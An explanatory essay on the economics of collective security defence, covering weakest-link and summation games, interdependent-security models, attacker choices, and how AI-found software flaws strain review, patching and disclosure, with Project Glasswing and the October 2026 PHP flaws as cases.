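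The groups played one round without communicating. The experimenters then reshuffled the groups without revealing any results. Before the second round, each student proposed a group total and made a non-binding pledge, which all the members saw. The table gives the average chance of reaching the threshold.

| Rule | Threshold | In silence | After pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | known | 30% | 90% |
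| Weakest-link | uncertain | 2% | 15% |
| Summation | known | 30% | 60% |
| Summation | uncertain | 37% | 50% |

The silent weakest-link groups with a known threshold illustrate the confidence problem. Contributing 15 tokens costs a student €3.50 and returns €0.75, so the student risks €2.75 to avoid losing €15. The risk is worth taking if there is more than an 18 per cent chance that the other nine will all contribute enough. If they choose independently, each must be at least 83 per cent likely to do so for the chance to be that high. Pledges gave students enough confidence in most groups, and 77 per cent of the students then contributed exactly what they had pledged.

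With an uncertain threshold, the results were nearly the opposite of what the equilibrium analysis suggests. Under summation, one more token raises the chance of success by about one percentage point, worth about €0.15 to the contributor. Even with the €0.05 return, this is well below the €0.50 price of the more expensive tokens, and the only symmetric equilibrium is for everybody to contribute nothing. Under weakest-link, a member who falls one token short of the others lowers the chance of success by nine points and loses about €1.36 personally. Cooperation should therefore survive under weakest-link and collapse under summation. In the experiment, however, uncertainty made no significant difference under summation but did severe damage under weakest-link.

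Average contributions hardly changed under either rule. A small number of low contributors did the damage. With a known threshold, 99 per cent of weakest-link players contributed at least 15 tokens after the pledges, but with an uncertain one, 17 per cent contributed less than that, including 5 per cent who contributed nothing. Four of the ten groups were certain to fail because they contained somebody who had contributed fewer than 10 tokens. Low contributors were even more common under summation, where 32 per cent of players contributed fewer than 15 tokens, but a quarter contributed all 20 and made up much of the difference.

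Even slight uncertainty about the threshold lowered success rates. When the threshold was between 14 and 16 tokens per person, weakest-link groups succeeded 46 per cent of the time after pledges, compared with 74 per cent for summation groups. Each treatment had only eight to ten groups, so the exact percentages are not very reliable, but the drop from 90 per cent to 15 per cent is too large to plausibly be chance.

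The summation result is less secure. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, ran a very similar summation game and found that uncertainty cut the success rate from 80 per cent to 7 per cent. In their follow-up experiment (2014), players pledged about as much as the Vienna students but contributed only about half of what they pledged. Carlsson and colleagues offer a possible explanation: Barrett and Dannenberg included five practice rounds, in which players may have learned not to rely on other people's pledges. If this is right, pledges could work well at first and badly after a few broken promises, which would be a problem for any defence that has to last for years.

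### How far do the results carry over to firms and states?

The stakes in these experiments were small. Students in Andreoni and colleagues' study earned an average of $12.85 for less than an hour, whereas a firm can lose its business to an attack. This difference may matter less than it seems to, since the predictions depend on the ratio of benefits to costs. In the ultimatum game, people behave much the same with $100 at stake as with $10. But $100 is far less than a security department's budget, and a student choosing alone at a screen isn't much like a ministry or a company board.

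Some laboratory conditions make cooperation harder than it is elsewhere. Players usually cannot talk, and even when they can, they cannot inspect each other's work or sign a contract. Firms and states can do all three. Van Huyck and colleagues' large groups therefore show what happens without any institutions, a situation real defenders rarely face.

Other features make cooperation easier. The players know the aggregation rule, their costs are usually the same, and everyone is able to make the highest effort. The Vienna experiment removed only one of these features, by hiding the threshold, and weakest-link provision mostly collapsed. Real defenders may not know the threshold, the others' costs or even which rule applies. The directions of these effects are therefore more believable than their sizes, and neither 15 per cent nor 90 should be used as an estimate for any real defence.

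The games also have no attacker, and the threshold is a fixed or random number that does not respond to what the players do. *Morshed* (2020) describes an experiment with an explicit security setting. In it, 145 students each spread 24 units of defence over the links of a network and then learned whether an attack had reached the asset they were protecting. They played ten rounds on each network and could earn $7.50 per network if their defence succeeded in a randomly chosen round. The experiment was designed to detect biases in how people allocate protection, which could weaken a defence even when nobody has a reason to free ride. But each student made the decisions of a single defender, so the results do not show whether several defenders would rely on one another successfully.

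### Do AI agents do better?

Researchers have begun to run the same games with AI agents, which increasingly work in teams. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open-weight models, whose published parameters let anyone run or alter them. Ten agents each chose an effort from 0 to 10 and earned twice the group's lowest effort, minus their own. They played five rounds in each simulation, and the researchers ran 50 simulations per model.

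In the weakest-link game, the models' play was close to the best outcome in 64 per cent of cases, making it the easiest of the six games in the study. The figure was 2.4 per cent in a summation-style public goods game, where the selfish choice is to keep everything. The models therefore did much better than large groups of people when success depended on confidence that others would contribute, but did very badly when each player could gain by free riding.

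The weakest-link figure probably overstates how well the agents coordinate. Each simulation used copies of one model, which tend to reason alike and so make the same choices, and that is most of what a weakest-link group needs. A defence shared by different firms' agents would not have this advantage. The models were also fairly small (0.6 to 70 billion parameters), so the results may not hold for the most capable systems of 2026. Larger models in the sample came closer to the best outcome, as did agents prompted to think about what the others would do.

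Coordination among AI agents is also harder when their goals differ. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments with a two-player game in which both players gain by making the same choice but prefer different ones. Models that cooperate readily in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, do poorly in this game. They improve when they have to predict the other player's move before choosing their own.

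Kumar and colleagues also tested whether behaviour in the games carries over to real work, which few laboratory studies do. They had the same models analyse data and write scientific reports in teams with a shared budget. After controlling for general ability, models whose effort in the weakest-link game was one standard deviation higher produced reports that scored 0.02 higher for accuracy, but 0.04 lower for quality and 0.10 lower for completeness, on scales from 0 to 1.

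## What changes when an attacker chooses where to strike?

The sea presses on every stretch of Anarchia's dike at once, whatever the islanders have built. An attacker usually has to choose where to strike, and can look at the defences first. One actor's protection can therefore push the attack onto another, and how much a weak spot matters depends on how easily the attacker can find it.

### Weakest link or weakest target?

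People describe a defence as "only as strong as its weakest link" in two different situations. In a weakest-link problem, one breach harms everyone, as when an intruder guesses one employee's password and then takes over the whole company's network. In a weakest-target problem, the attacker strikes the least protected actor, and only that actor bears the loss. For example, a thief who tries car doors along a street until one opens harms only the owner of that car.

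Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, analyse both situations with one model. Each actor has an expected loss of pL, where p is the chance of an attack and L is the damage. It can buy protection, such as a firewall, which makes an attack less likely to succeed. It can also buy self-insurance, such as backups, which makes a successful attack less costly. One actor's protection can affect the others, but its insurance affects only itself. An actor that starts with wealth M expects to end up with

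M − pL(1 − s)(1 − H) − be − cs

Here e is an actor's level of protection and s is its level of insurance, both between 0 and 1, and b and c are the prices of full protection and full insurance. H is the chance that the defence holds for that actor. Under weakest-link, H is the lowest e in the group for every actor. Under weakest-target, H is 0 for the actor with the lowest e (or actors, if several tie) and 1 for everyone else.

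Suppose ten actors each have an expected loss of 10, and each can buy full protection for 4 or full insurance for 5. Under weakest-link, the best outcome is for all ten to protect themselves fully, at a total cost of 40, and this is an equilibrium. But if the lowest level of protection in the group is below five-sixths of full protection, each actor does better to buy insurance than to match that level, and the group pays 50 in total. Grossklags and colleagues conclude that in a large group, the slightest rumour that one member will defect is enough to make everyone switch to insurance.

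When the attacker strikes the weakest target, no set of fixed choices is stable. Johnson, Grossklags and colleagues (2011) prove this case by case in *Nash Equilibria for Weakest Target Security Games with Heterogeneous Agents*. If nobody has any protection, any actor can escape the attack by buying a tiny amount. If everybody has the same positive amount, the attacker hits them all, and each could save money by buying none. If the amounts differ, the better protected actors can save money by cutting back to just above the lowest amount.

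The actors therefore have to randomise. Under the formula in Johnson and colleagues' paper, with the numbers above, each actor buys full protection 77 per cent of the time, full insurance 7 per cent of the time, and partial protection the rest of the time. Each expects to lose 5 in spending and damage combined, so the group expects to lose 50. A planner could cut this to little more than 5 by insuring one actor, leaving it unprotected, and having the other nine buy a token amount of protection. Johnson and colleagues call the unprotected actor a sacrificial lamb. A honeypot, a decoy computer set up to attract attackers, can play the same part at less cost.

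When an attacker strikes the weakest target, defenders who set their own budgets spend too much, because most of the money only changes who the victim is. The usual worry about public goods is that people spend too little, but here an authority that made everyone spend more would add to the waste.

This conclusion depends on the attacker always being able to breach the weakest actor, however good its protection. Grossklags and colleagues also consider a version in which full protection stops the attack. Full protection is cheaper than insurance in their example, so all ten actors buy it to avoid being the weakest. This costs them 40 in total, compared with 5 for a sacrificial lamb, but nobody suffers a breach.

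The idea that the victim alone bears the loss does not always hold. In one of the paper's own examples, an attacker takes over poorly protected computers to send spam, which everybody receives. If an attacker can use one victim to harm the others, the defence is closer to weakest-link, and sacrificing one actor is bad advice.

### What the attacker can see

Protection diverts an attack only if the attacker knows about it. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) illustrates this with burglar alarms. If a burglar picks one of ten identical houses at random, each has a 10 per cent chance of being the target. If one owner installs an alarm and puts up a sign, the burglar avoids that house, and the risk to each of the other nine rises to 11 per cent.

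A hidden alarm connected to the police station doesn't make a burglar avoid that house, but if he knows that some houses have one, the whole street becomes less attractive. LoJack, a concealed device for tracking stolen cars, works the same way. Kunreuther and Heal cite a 1998 study by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt, who estimated that in high-crime areas the benefit to society of an additional LoJack was up to 15 times its cost, while its owner received less than a tenth of that benefit. Owners therefore have too little incentive to buy hidden protection and too much to buy visible protection.

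### Interdependent security

Kunreuther and Heal's main model concerns actors who can block attacks that reach them directly, but not attacks that arrive through somebody else. Their example is an airline that can screen the bags its own passengers check in but has no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988 was in a bag that started in Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and London without being inspected at either airport.

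Suppose there are two airlines. An airline that does not screen bags has a 20 per cent chance (p) of losing a plane to a bomb in one of its own passengers' bags. It also exposes the other airline to a 10 per cent chance (q) of losing a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from the unscreened airline. A loss costs 100 (L) and screening costs 19. These probabilities are far higher than on real flights, but they keep the arithmetic simple. The table gives one airline's expected costs.

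| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not |
|---|---|---|
| It screens | 19 | 19 + 10 = 29 |
| It does not screen | 20 | 20 + 8 = 28 |

The last entry contains 8 rather than 10 because a transferred bomb does further damage only if the airline hasn't already lost the plane to one of its own bags, which is true 80 per cent of the time.

An airline should therefore screen only if the other one does. There are two equilibria, one in which both screen and one in which neither does, and each airline is better off by 9 in the first. An airline will pay up to pL (here 20) for screening if the other airline screens, but only up to p(1 − q)L (here 18) if the other does not. It will pay less in the second case because screening is wasted whenever a bag transferred from the other airline would have destroyed the plane anyway.

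How much screening costs determines what kind of problem the airlines have:

- Below 18, each will screen whatever the other does.
- Between 18 and 20, each will screen if it can be sure that the other will.
- Between 20 and 28, neither will screen, although both would gain if both did. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and assurances don't help.
- Above 28, screening costs the airlines more than it is worth to them.

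The higher the contagion risk q, the closer a defence is to weakest-link. If q were 0, neither airline would need to consider what the other did. If q were 1, an airline with a careless partner would gain nothing from screening, as under the strict weakest-link rule. At values in between, an actor gains something from protecting itself, but less than it would if its partners were careful.

An actor can sometimes block the indirect route as well. When Kunreuther and Heal wrote, El Al, the Israeli airline, was the only one that screened transferred bags, which is much like building Brooks's inland dike. Vaccination also protects against infection from anyone, and this reverses the incentives, because each person has less reason to get vaccinated as more of the others do. Some therefore get the vaccine and others free ride on them.

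In *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game*, Naghizadeh and Liu (2013) object to the assumption that investing makes an actor completely safe from direct attack, since no security technology stops every threat. If screening misses some bombs, it is worth less than the model implies, and both thresholds are lower.

### Attacks that spread, and tipping

Kunreuther and Heal show that as the number of actors grows, it makes a large difference whether the threat is like a bomb, which can explode only once, or like a computer virus, which can infect every machine on a network. The table applies their formulas to the same values of p, q and L, and gives the most an actor would pay for protection if no other actor had any.

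| Number of actors | Airlines | Computers on a network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 10 | 18.1 | 7.7 |
| 50 | 18.1 | 0.1 |

Adding airlines increases the number of careless ones, but it also makes a dangerous bag less likely to end up on any particular airline, and the two effects roughly cancel out. On a network, each unprotected computer is another source of infection for all the others. In a network of 50 computers, an owner acting alone has almost no reason to buy protection at any price.

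The same sensitivity to others can help the defenders. On a network of ten computers, an owner will pay up to 20 for protection if all the others have it, 18 if one does not, 16.2 if two do not and 14.6 if three do not. Suppose protection costs 15. If six computers have it, each of the remaining four owners sees three other unprotected machines and does nothing. If a seventh owner buys protection, each of the last three sees only two and buys it too. Once all ten have protection, nobody gains by giving it up. Kunreuther and Heal call this tipping, a term they take from the economist Thomas Schelling.

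When actors differ, persuading one to buy protection may be enough to bring in a second, and then a third. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, give conditions for such cascades. Their *Modeling interdependent risks* (2007) finds that the smallest group able to tip everyone else into buying protection is also the cheapest to recruit. To protect all ten computers, someone would thus have to persuade only seven owners. But tipping works only if protection is worth its price to an owner whose neighbours are all protected. If it cost 24, the tenth owner would refuse even after the other nine had bought it.

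### How hard will the attacker try?

Kunreuther and Heal treat the probabilities p and q as fixed, although they acknowledge that terrorists may respond to security measures. In the last part of his paper, Varian considers an attacker who chooses how much effort to make. The chance that the defence holds depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. The outcome depends on which side has the lower ratio of cost per unit of effort to potential gain. If the defender does, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to keep the attacker away. If the attacker does, the defender has to make its maximum effort, and the attacker makes enough effort to keep the defender at that maximum.

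For example, a defender with 10 at stake and a cost of 1 per unit has a cost-to-stake ratio of 0.1. An attacker who would gain 4 and also pays 1 per unit has a ratio of 0.25, so he gives up. If a new tool cuts his cost to 0.2, his ratio falls to 0.05 and their positions reverse, even though the defender is no less careful.

The comparison of ratios is more believable than the exact effort levels. Each unit of protection adds less than the one before, so each unit of attack, which subtracts from protection, must do more damage than the last. An attacker who finds it worthwhile to attack at all should therefore use everything he has, whereas Varian's attacker stops partway.

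Varian's contest takes place on a single front. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, study a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. When there are many fronts, the defender's expected payoff is zero even if it has an advantage on each, and it sometimes surrenders without making any effort. For example, a defender with an independent 90 per cent chance of holding each of fifty fronts has only a 0.5 per cent chance of holding them all.

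*The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2017) reports a laboratory test of a contest between attackers and defenders of a weakest-link network. Attackers tended to strike one randomly chosen target, even in a version of the game where theory predicted they would attack every target. This tendency might not carry over to automated attacks, since software can try every target with little extra effort.

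### Cheap attempts and early warnings

Suppose a defence has 100 sites, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of failing if attacked. An attacker who can make only one attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success. If the time and money needed for each attempt fall until he can try all 100 sites, the chance of at least one breach rises to 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. To bring this back to 1 per cent, the defenders would have to reduce each site's chance of failure to about one in 10,000.

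It matters here whether the sites fail independently. If all 100 sites run the same software and share its flaws, they may all hold or all fail. The chance of a breach is then still only 1 per cent, but a breach would affect every site.

Real sites are also unequal. Suppose 99 of them each have a 0.01 per cent chance of failing and one careless site has a 50 per cent chance.

| What the attacker can do | Chance of a breach |
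|---|---|
| Attack one site at random | 0.5% |
| Find the careless site and attack it | 50% |
| Attack every site | 50% |

If an attacker gets one attempt at a random site, the chance of a breach is the average of the sites' chances of failure. Reducing the chance of failure by a given amount is equally useful at any site, as under summation, and 99 careful sites largely make up for one careless site. If the attacker can search for the careless site, or try them all, that site alone determines almost the whole risk. When attacks take fewer resources, a defence can therefore move from summation towards weakest-link even if the defenders have changed nothing.

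This matters to the whole group only if one breach harms everyone. If each victim bears its own loss, an attacker who needs few resources for each attempt can try everyone instead of choosing a target. One actor's protection then no longer pushes the attack onto its neighbours, so actors stop competing to avoid being the weakest target.

In these calculations, the attacker can fail any number of times without consequences. Suppose instead that he tries the sites one at a time, that each failed attempt has a 10 per cent chance of alerting the defenders, and that one alert lets all of them block the attack. With 100 equal sites, the chance of a breach then falls from 63 per cent to 9 per cent. If each failed attempt has a 50 per cent chance of alerting them, it falls to 2 per cent.

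Detection of this kind is close to best-shot, because one defender who notices the attack protects all the others. Having many sites also becomes less of a handicap, since each is another chance to detect the attacker. Grossklags and colleagues mention that a carefully monitored honeypot can provide early warning of new kinds of attack, which is a better reason to set one up than diverting the attacker.

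This reversal happens only if the warning reaches the other defenders before the attacker does and they can act on it. If the attacker strikes all 100 sites in the same minute, the chance of a breach is 63 per cent again, however good the detection.

### A test for classifying a defence

The test applies to one stage of a defence at a time and consists of four questions:

- **Does one actor's failure harm the others?** If it does, the stage is weakest-link, or weaker-link if the others can partly protect themselves. If the loss stays with whoever failed and the attacker has to choose a victim, it is a case of weakest target.
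- **Does one actor's success protect the others?** If one success is enough for everyone, the stage is best-shot. If further successes still add something, it is better-shot.
- **Do efforts substitute for each other?** If one more unit from any actor makes up for one less from another, the stage is summation.
- **Can the attacker search for the gap?** If he can find the weakest actor, or try everyone cheaply without raising the alarm, that actor matters far more than an average would suggest.

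In baggage screening, one airline's failure can destroy another's plane, and careful screening by one does not make up for carelessness by another. A bomber can also look for the laxest airport. But an airline that screens its own passengers' bags still removes part of its risk, so screening is weaker-link rather than strictly weakest-link. Warning other airlines about a new type of bomb is a separate stage of defence and is close to best-shot, because one airline's discovery can protect all of them.

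## Which rule governs defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks?

A flaw in a program goes through several stages before it stops being dangerous. Somebody has to find it and report it to the maintainers, who look after the program's code. The maintainers have to check the report, and somebody has to write a fix, called a patch. Then everyone who runs the program has to install the patch. The table applies the test from the previous section to each stage.

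| Stage | Aggregation rule | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Best-shot | One report is enough to alert the maintainers |
| Reviewing the report | Summation within a project; weakest-link for a user who depends on many projects | Volunteers can share the work on their own project but can't easily do another project's |
| Writing the fix | Best-shot | The same patch works on every copy of the program |
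| Installing the fix | Weakest target for isolated users; weakest-link where systems trust each other | A late installer endangers either itself alone or everything that trusts it |

### Finding flaws

The AI developer Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to find flaws in widely used software before attackers do. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that can find and exploit flaws on its own. It did not release the model to the public because it thought no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

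The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. According to AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports that the project later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries.

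Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Anthropic model.

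Finding any single flaw is a best-shot good, because a second report of the same flaw adds nothing. But a large program can have hundreds of flaws, and different searchers find different ones, so their efforts add up across the whole program.

Finding flaws is a best-shot good only if the finder tells the others. A partner that finds a flaw in shared code and fixes only its own copy protects nobody else. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that by late May, Anthropic had let partners share their findings more widely, including with regulators and open-source maintainers.

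A software company that searches its own products for flaws plausibly passes Barrett's test for paying the whole cost alone. The same may be true of Anthropic, which runs much of its infrastructure on the open-source projects it searched. But attackers benefit from the best-shot rule too. An attacker who finds a flaw first can use it against everyone who runs the program, however many defenders were looking.

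### Reviewing reports

Open-source projects publish their code for anyone to use, and volunteers maintain many of them. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 of these projects, and by 22 May it had flagged 23,019 possible flaws. Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer, recorded in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of those flaws, or 6 per cent.

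That ratio understates how much repair was under way. By convention, whoever finds a flaw gives the maintainers 90 days to fix it before making it public, and Anthropic was still early in that period. Some maintainers also release patches without announcing them, so Anthropic may not have known about every fix. At the maintainers' request, Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the reports without human review, and any that were mistaken needed no patch. Maintainers had patched 75 of 530 flaws of high or critical severity (14 per cent).

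But Anthropic also acknowledges a shortage of capacity among maintainers. Several said they were severely overstretched, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic's latest count (2026) suggests that the shortage has continued.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
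| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a known patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog of unpatched flaws tripled even though the share with a patch doubled. Even if all 629 patches had been for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 per cent of those flaws would have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of those reports were probably mistaken, but the 90-day period can't explain why the other flaws had no patch, since it had ended for all of them by late August. The two columns are not exactly comparable, because Anthropic has since stopped counting duplicates and some reports that it withdrew.

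A simple example shows why finding more flaws doesn't help at this stage. Suppose a project's volunteers can deal with two reports a week, but three arrive. After 26 weeks, 26 reports are waiting, and a new one will wait 13 weeks, or just over 90 days. If finders double their output to six reports a week, the volunteers still fix only two flaws a week, and the wait reaches 90 days in less than seven weeks.

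Mistaken reports make the queue longer. In October 2026, Anthropic launched an opt-in scanning service for projects that leaves the checking to maintainers. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, covers the results for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. It reports that curl's maintainers decided 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine.

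Within a project, another volunteer's time adds to the total. Moving that time to a different project is much harder, because reviewing a report requires knowledge of the code. If a hospital's systems use code from fifty projects and an attacker can get in through any of them, the hospital's safety therefore depends on the project that is slowest to repair its flaws, rather than on the average project.

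Companies that fix their own code do much better. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic sells, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A company that owns the code gets much of the benefit of fixing it, can pay people to do the work, and has no reason to wait for somebody else, whereas volunteers do repairs that mostly benefit strangers.

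Glasswing's funding helps more with finding vulnerabilities than with reviewing them. The credits were worth up to 25 times as much as the cash donations. The $35 million Anthropic committed to open-source security in August also came as credits, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Credits can help maintainers draft patches and sort reports, but someone who understands the project still has to check the results.

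Akrites, which the Linux Foundation launched on 25 June with about 20 founding members, is closer to the theory's recommendation. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), it gives critical open-source projects a shared team for responding to security problems. If its staff can move to whichever project has the longest queue, reviewing becomes more like summation across projects as well as within them.

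### Can outsiders check the numbers?

Most of the figures on Glasswing come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in its model looking impressive. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. He also denied that the model is better than others at finding flaws. As a reader commented under his post, the missing data make his denial hard to establish too.

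Publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, which is a good reason for secrecy. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes a partial solution. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters that is computed from a document and changes if the document is altered. When Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic has not rewritten the finding since.

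This prevents Anthropic from changing its claims afterwards, but a hash does not show that a finding is real or serious. Outsiders can judge that only once the details are public, and most are not. In June, VulnCheck noted that Anthropic claimed 88 public advisories, but its list of findings showed only 27 fixes. In November, VulnCheck found 217 entries on the list marked as fixed, while Anthropic reported 629 patches. VulnCheck also searched public records and found 442 numbered flaws credited to Anthropic, so the list probably undercounts the fixes.

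Some of VulnCheck's criticisms are weaker than others. It counted 1,670 duplicates in November, up from two in September, and took them as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. But Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of its own findings. The rise therefore shows that Anthropic had been counting some flaws twice. This supports Schneier's suspicion of the totals but is little evidence of how fast others are finding the same flaws.

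The exact size of the backlog is therefore uncertain. It is easier to believe that people have been finding flaws faster than they are repaired, because other evidence supports this too. Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in other companies' software, now finds several a week in programs where it once found a few a year. In Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the team describes the parts of its process that require negotiating with software vendors as "quickly becoming unmanageable".

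### Installing the fix

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, and warns that many users may not have installed it. Which rule governs installation depends on how a user's computer is connected to others. If someone who uses a computer only for personal files installs a patch late, the loss is mostly their own, as in the weakest-target case. In a company where one server accepts instructions from another without further checks, a single unpatched machine can expose all of them, so installation follows the weakest-link rule.

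A company can reduce the effect of the weakest-link rule by building its own version of Brooks's inland dike. Anthropic's update recommends requiring more than a password to log in, choosing safer default settings and keeping detailed logs. These measures limit the damage when somebody installs a patch late.

Organisations are slow to install patches. Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that the median time they took to finish doing so had risen from 32 to 43 days, according to The Costa Rica News (2026). A report that the credit-rating firm Moody's published on 19 October 2026 found longer medians of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to have exploited and 107 days for others, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). The Moody's data, from February 2026, covered flaws disclosed over the previous two years, and the firm cautioned that the times may have changed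 since then. Because the two studies use different data, the gap between 43 and 87 days does not show a trend.

A median can also make a weakest-link stage look safer than it is, because that stage depends on the last system to install the patch. Suppose ten systems trust one another, and each has an even chance of installing a patch in any 43-day period, independently of the rest. After 43 days, half of them will typically have the patch, but the chance that all ten have it is only 0.1 per cent. That chance passes 50 per cent only after about 168 days. One department often manages all of a company's machines, so assuming independence is too pessimistic for some companies, but the last system still gets the patch later than the typical one.

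Installing a patch late usually does no harm, because attackers ignore most flaws. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's threat intelligence group saw attackers exploit only 0.23 per cent of the flaws disclosed in 2026. The group also found that disclosures of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. An organisation that could tell which flaws attackers were likely to exploit could patch those first and take longer over the rest. Moody's medians suggest that organisations do this only to a limited extent, since they patched exploited flaws just 20 days sooner than others.

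Exploitation is nevertheless increasing. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that, in the same Google research, attackers exploited an average of 18 flaws a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. Zero-days, which attackers exploit before a fix exists, rose only from eight a month to 11. That leaves about seven known flaws exploited a month, up from 2.5 in 2025. One busy campaign can change averages this small, and Google warns against reading too much into the monthly counts.

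### How a published fix can raise the risk

Patches are public, so attackers can study the changed code, which suggests where the flaw was. Every machine without the patch still has that flaw. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* (2026) reports that Google has found a system that uses AI to analyse patches this way and then attack websites that have not yet updated, without a human approving each step. AI therefore shortens the time users have to install a fix safely.

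Here is an example with invented numbers. While a flaw is secret, each machine has a 0.01 per cent chance per day of a successful attack, because a few attackers might find the flaw themselves. After the maintainers publish a patch, the daily risk for a machine without it rises to 0.5 per cent.

| What happens | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|
| The flaw stays secret and unpatched for a year | 3.6% |
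| The machine installs the patch after 2 days | 1% |
| The machine installs the patch after 43 days | 19% |
| The machine installs the patch after 87 days | 35% |

Publishing a patch is an odd kind of public good because it helps only the users who install it promptly and leaves everyone else worse off than before.

Even so, the case for publishing a patch quickly grows stronger as the flaw becomes easier for others to find. If AI makes it easy for attackers to find flaws independently, the daily risk of keeping a flaw secret rises. At 0.2 per cent a day, a year of secrecy would carry a 52 per cent chance of a successful attack, so even the machine that takes 87 days would be better off with a published patch.

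Anthropic and Google have accepted this argument. From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws before it makes them public, and 45 days to fix others. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic now thinks that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Google's Project Zero will cut its own deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

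Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether to delay publishing technical details once a patch exists. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company will generally wait 30 days before publishing full details, to give users time to install the patch. Project Zero has dropped a similar 30-day delay because it assumes that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as they have the patch, and it believes the delay only gives users a false sense of secrecy. The disagreement is essentially about which attackers matter most. A delay does little against those who can work from the patch alone, but it may still hold back those who need the technical details.

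Shorter deadlines help only where maintainers have the means to meet them. A large vendor that has put off repairs can assign more engineers, but a volunteer project with a 13-week queue can't, so a 30-day deadline would mean that most of its flaws become public before it has fixed them. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* (2026), the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". To limit this problem, Anthropic's policy is to include a suggested patch where possible, agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports, and allow a 14-day extension to maintainers who are making progress.

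### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The PHP2Shell flaws show how quickly the stages can follow one another. PHP is a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, and the flaws let attackers run their own code on a web server without logging in. They went unnoticed for more than ten years, until a single researcher found them in one week with the help of AI. The same work would once have taken a specialised team months.

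| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2026 | The researcher finds the flaws |
| 17 October | A cloud provider detects an attempt to exploit them |
| 21 October | PHP releases emergency patches |
| Shortly afterwards | New ways of exploiting the flaws appear within hours, and larger attacks follow |
| 23 October | PHP warns of another, less likely way to attack some servers and recommends a temporary precaution |

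No patch was available from 17 to 21 October, so users could not have protected themselves during that time by installing updates faster, although other measures might have helped. It is unclear from the available accounts whether the attackers found the flaws themselves or learned of them from someone else.

Writing the patches was a best-shot task that PHP's maintainers completed for everyone, but after 21 October each server's safety depended on whether its owner had installed them. According to OffSeq (2026), PHP released patches for three older versions as well as the currently supported ones, but millions of servers remained vulnerable. The Hacker News' *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk* (2026) describes a further warning on 23 October, but it concerned only unusual configurations, and PHP left the fix for its next routine release.

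### Does early access give defenders enough time?

The case for restricting a powerful model to defenders is that they can find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable model. How long this head start lasts depends partly on open-weight models, because their developers can't withdraw access or control how people use them. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the most capable models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from a previous estimate of six to ten months. Moody's cites the July estimate in its October report.

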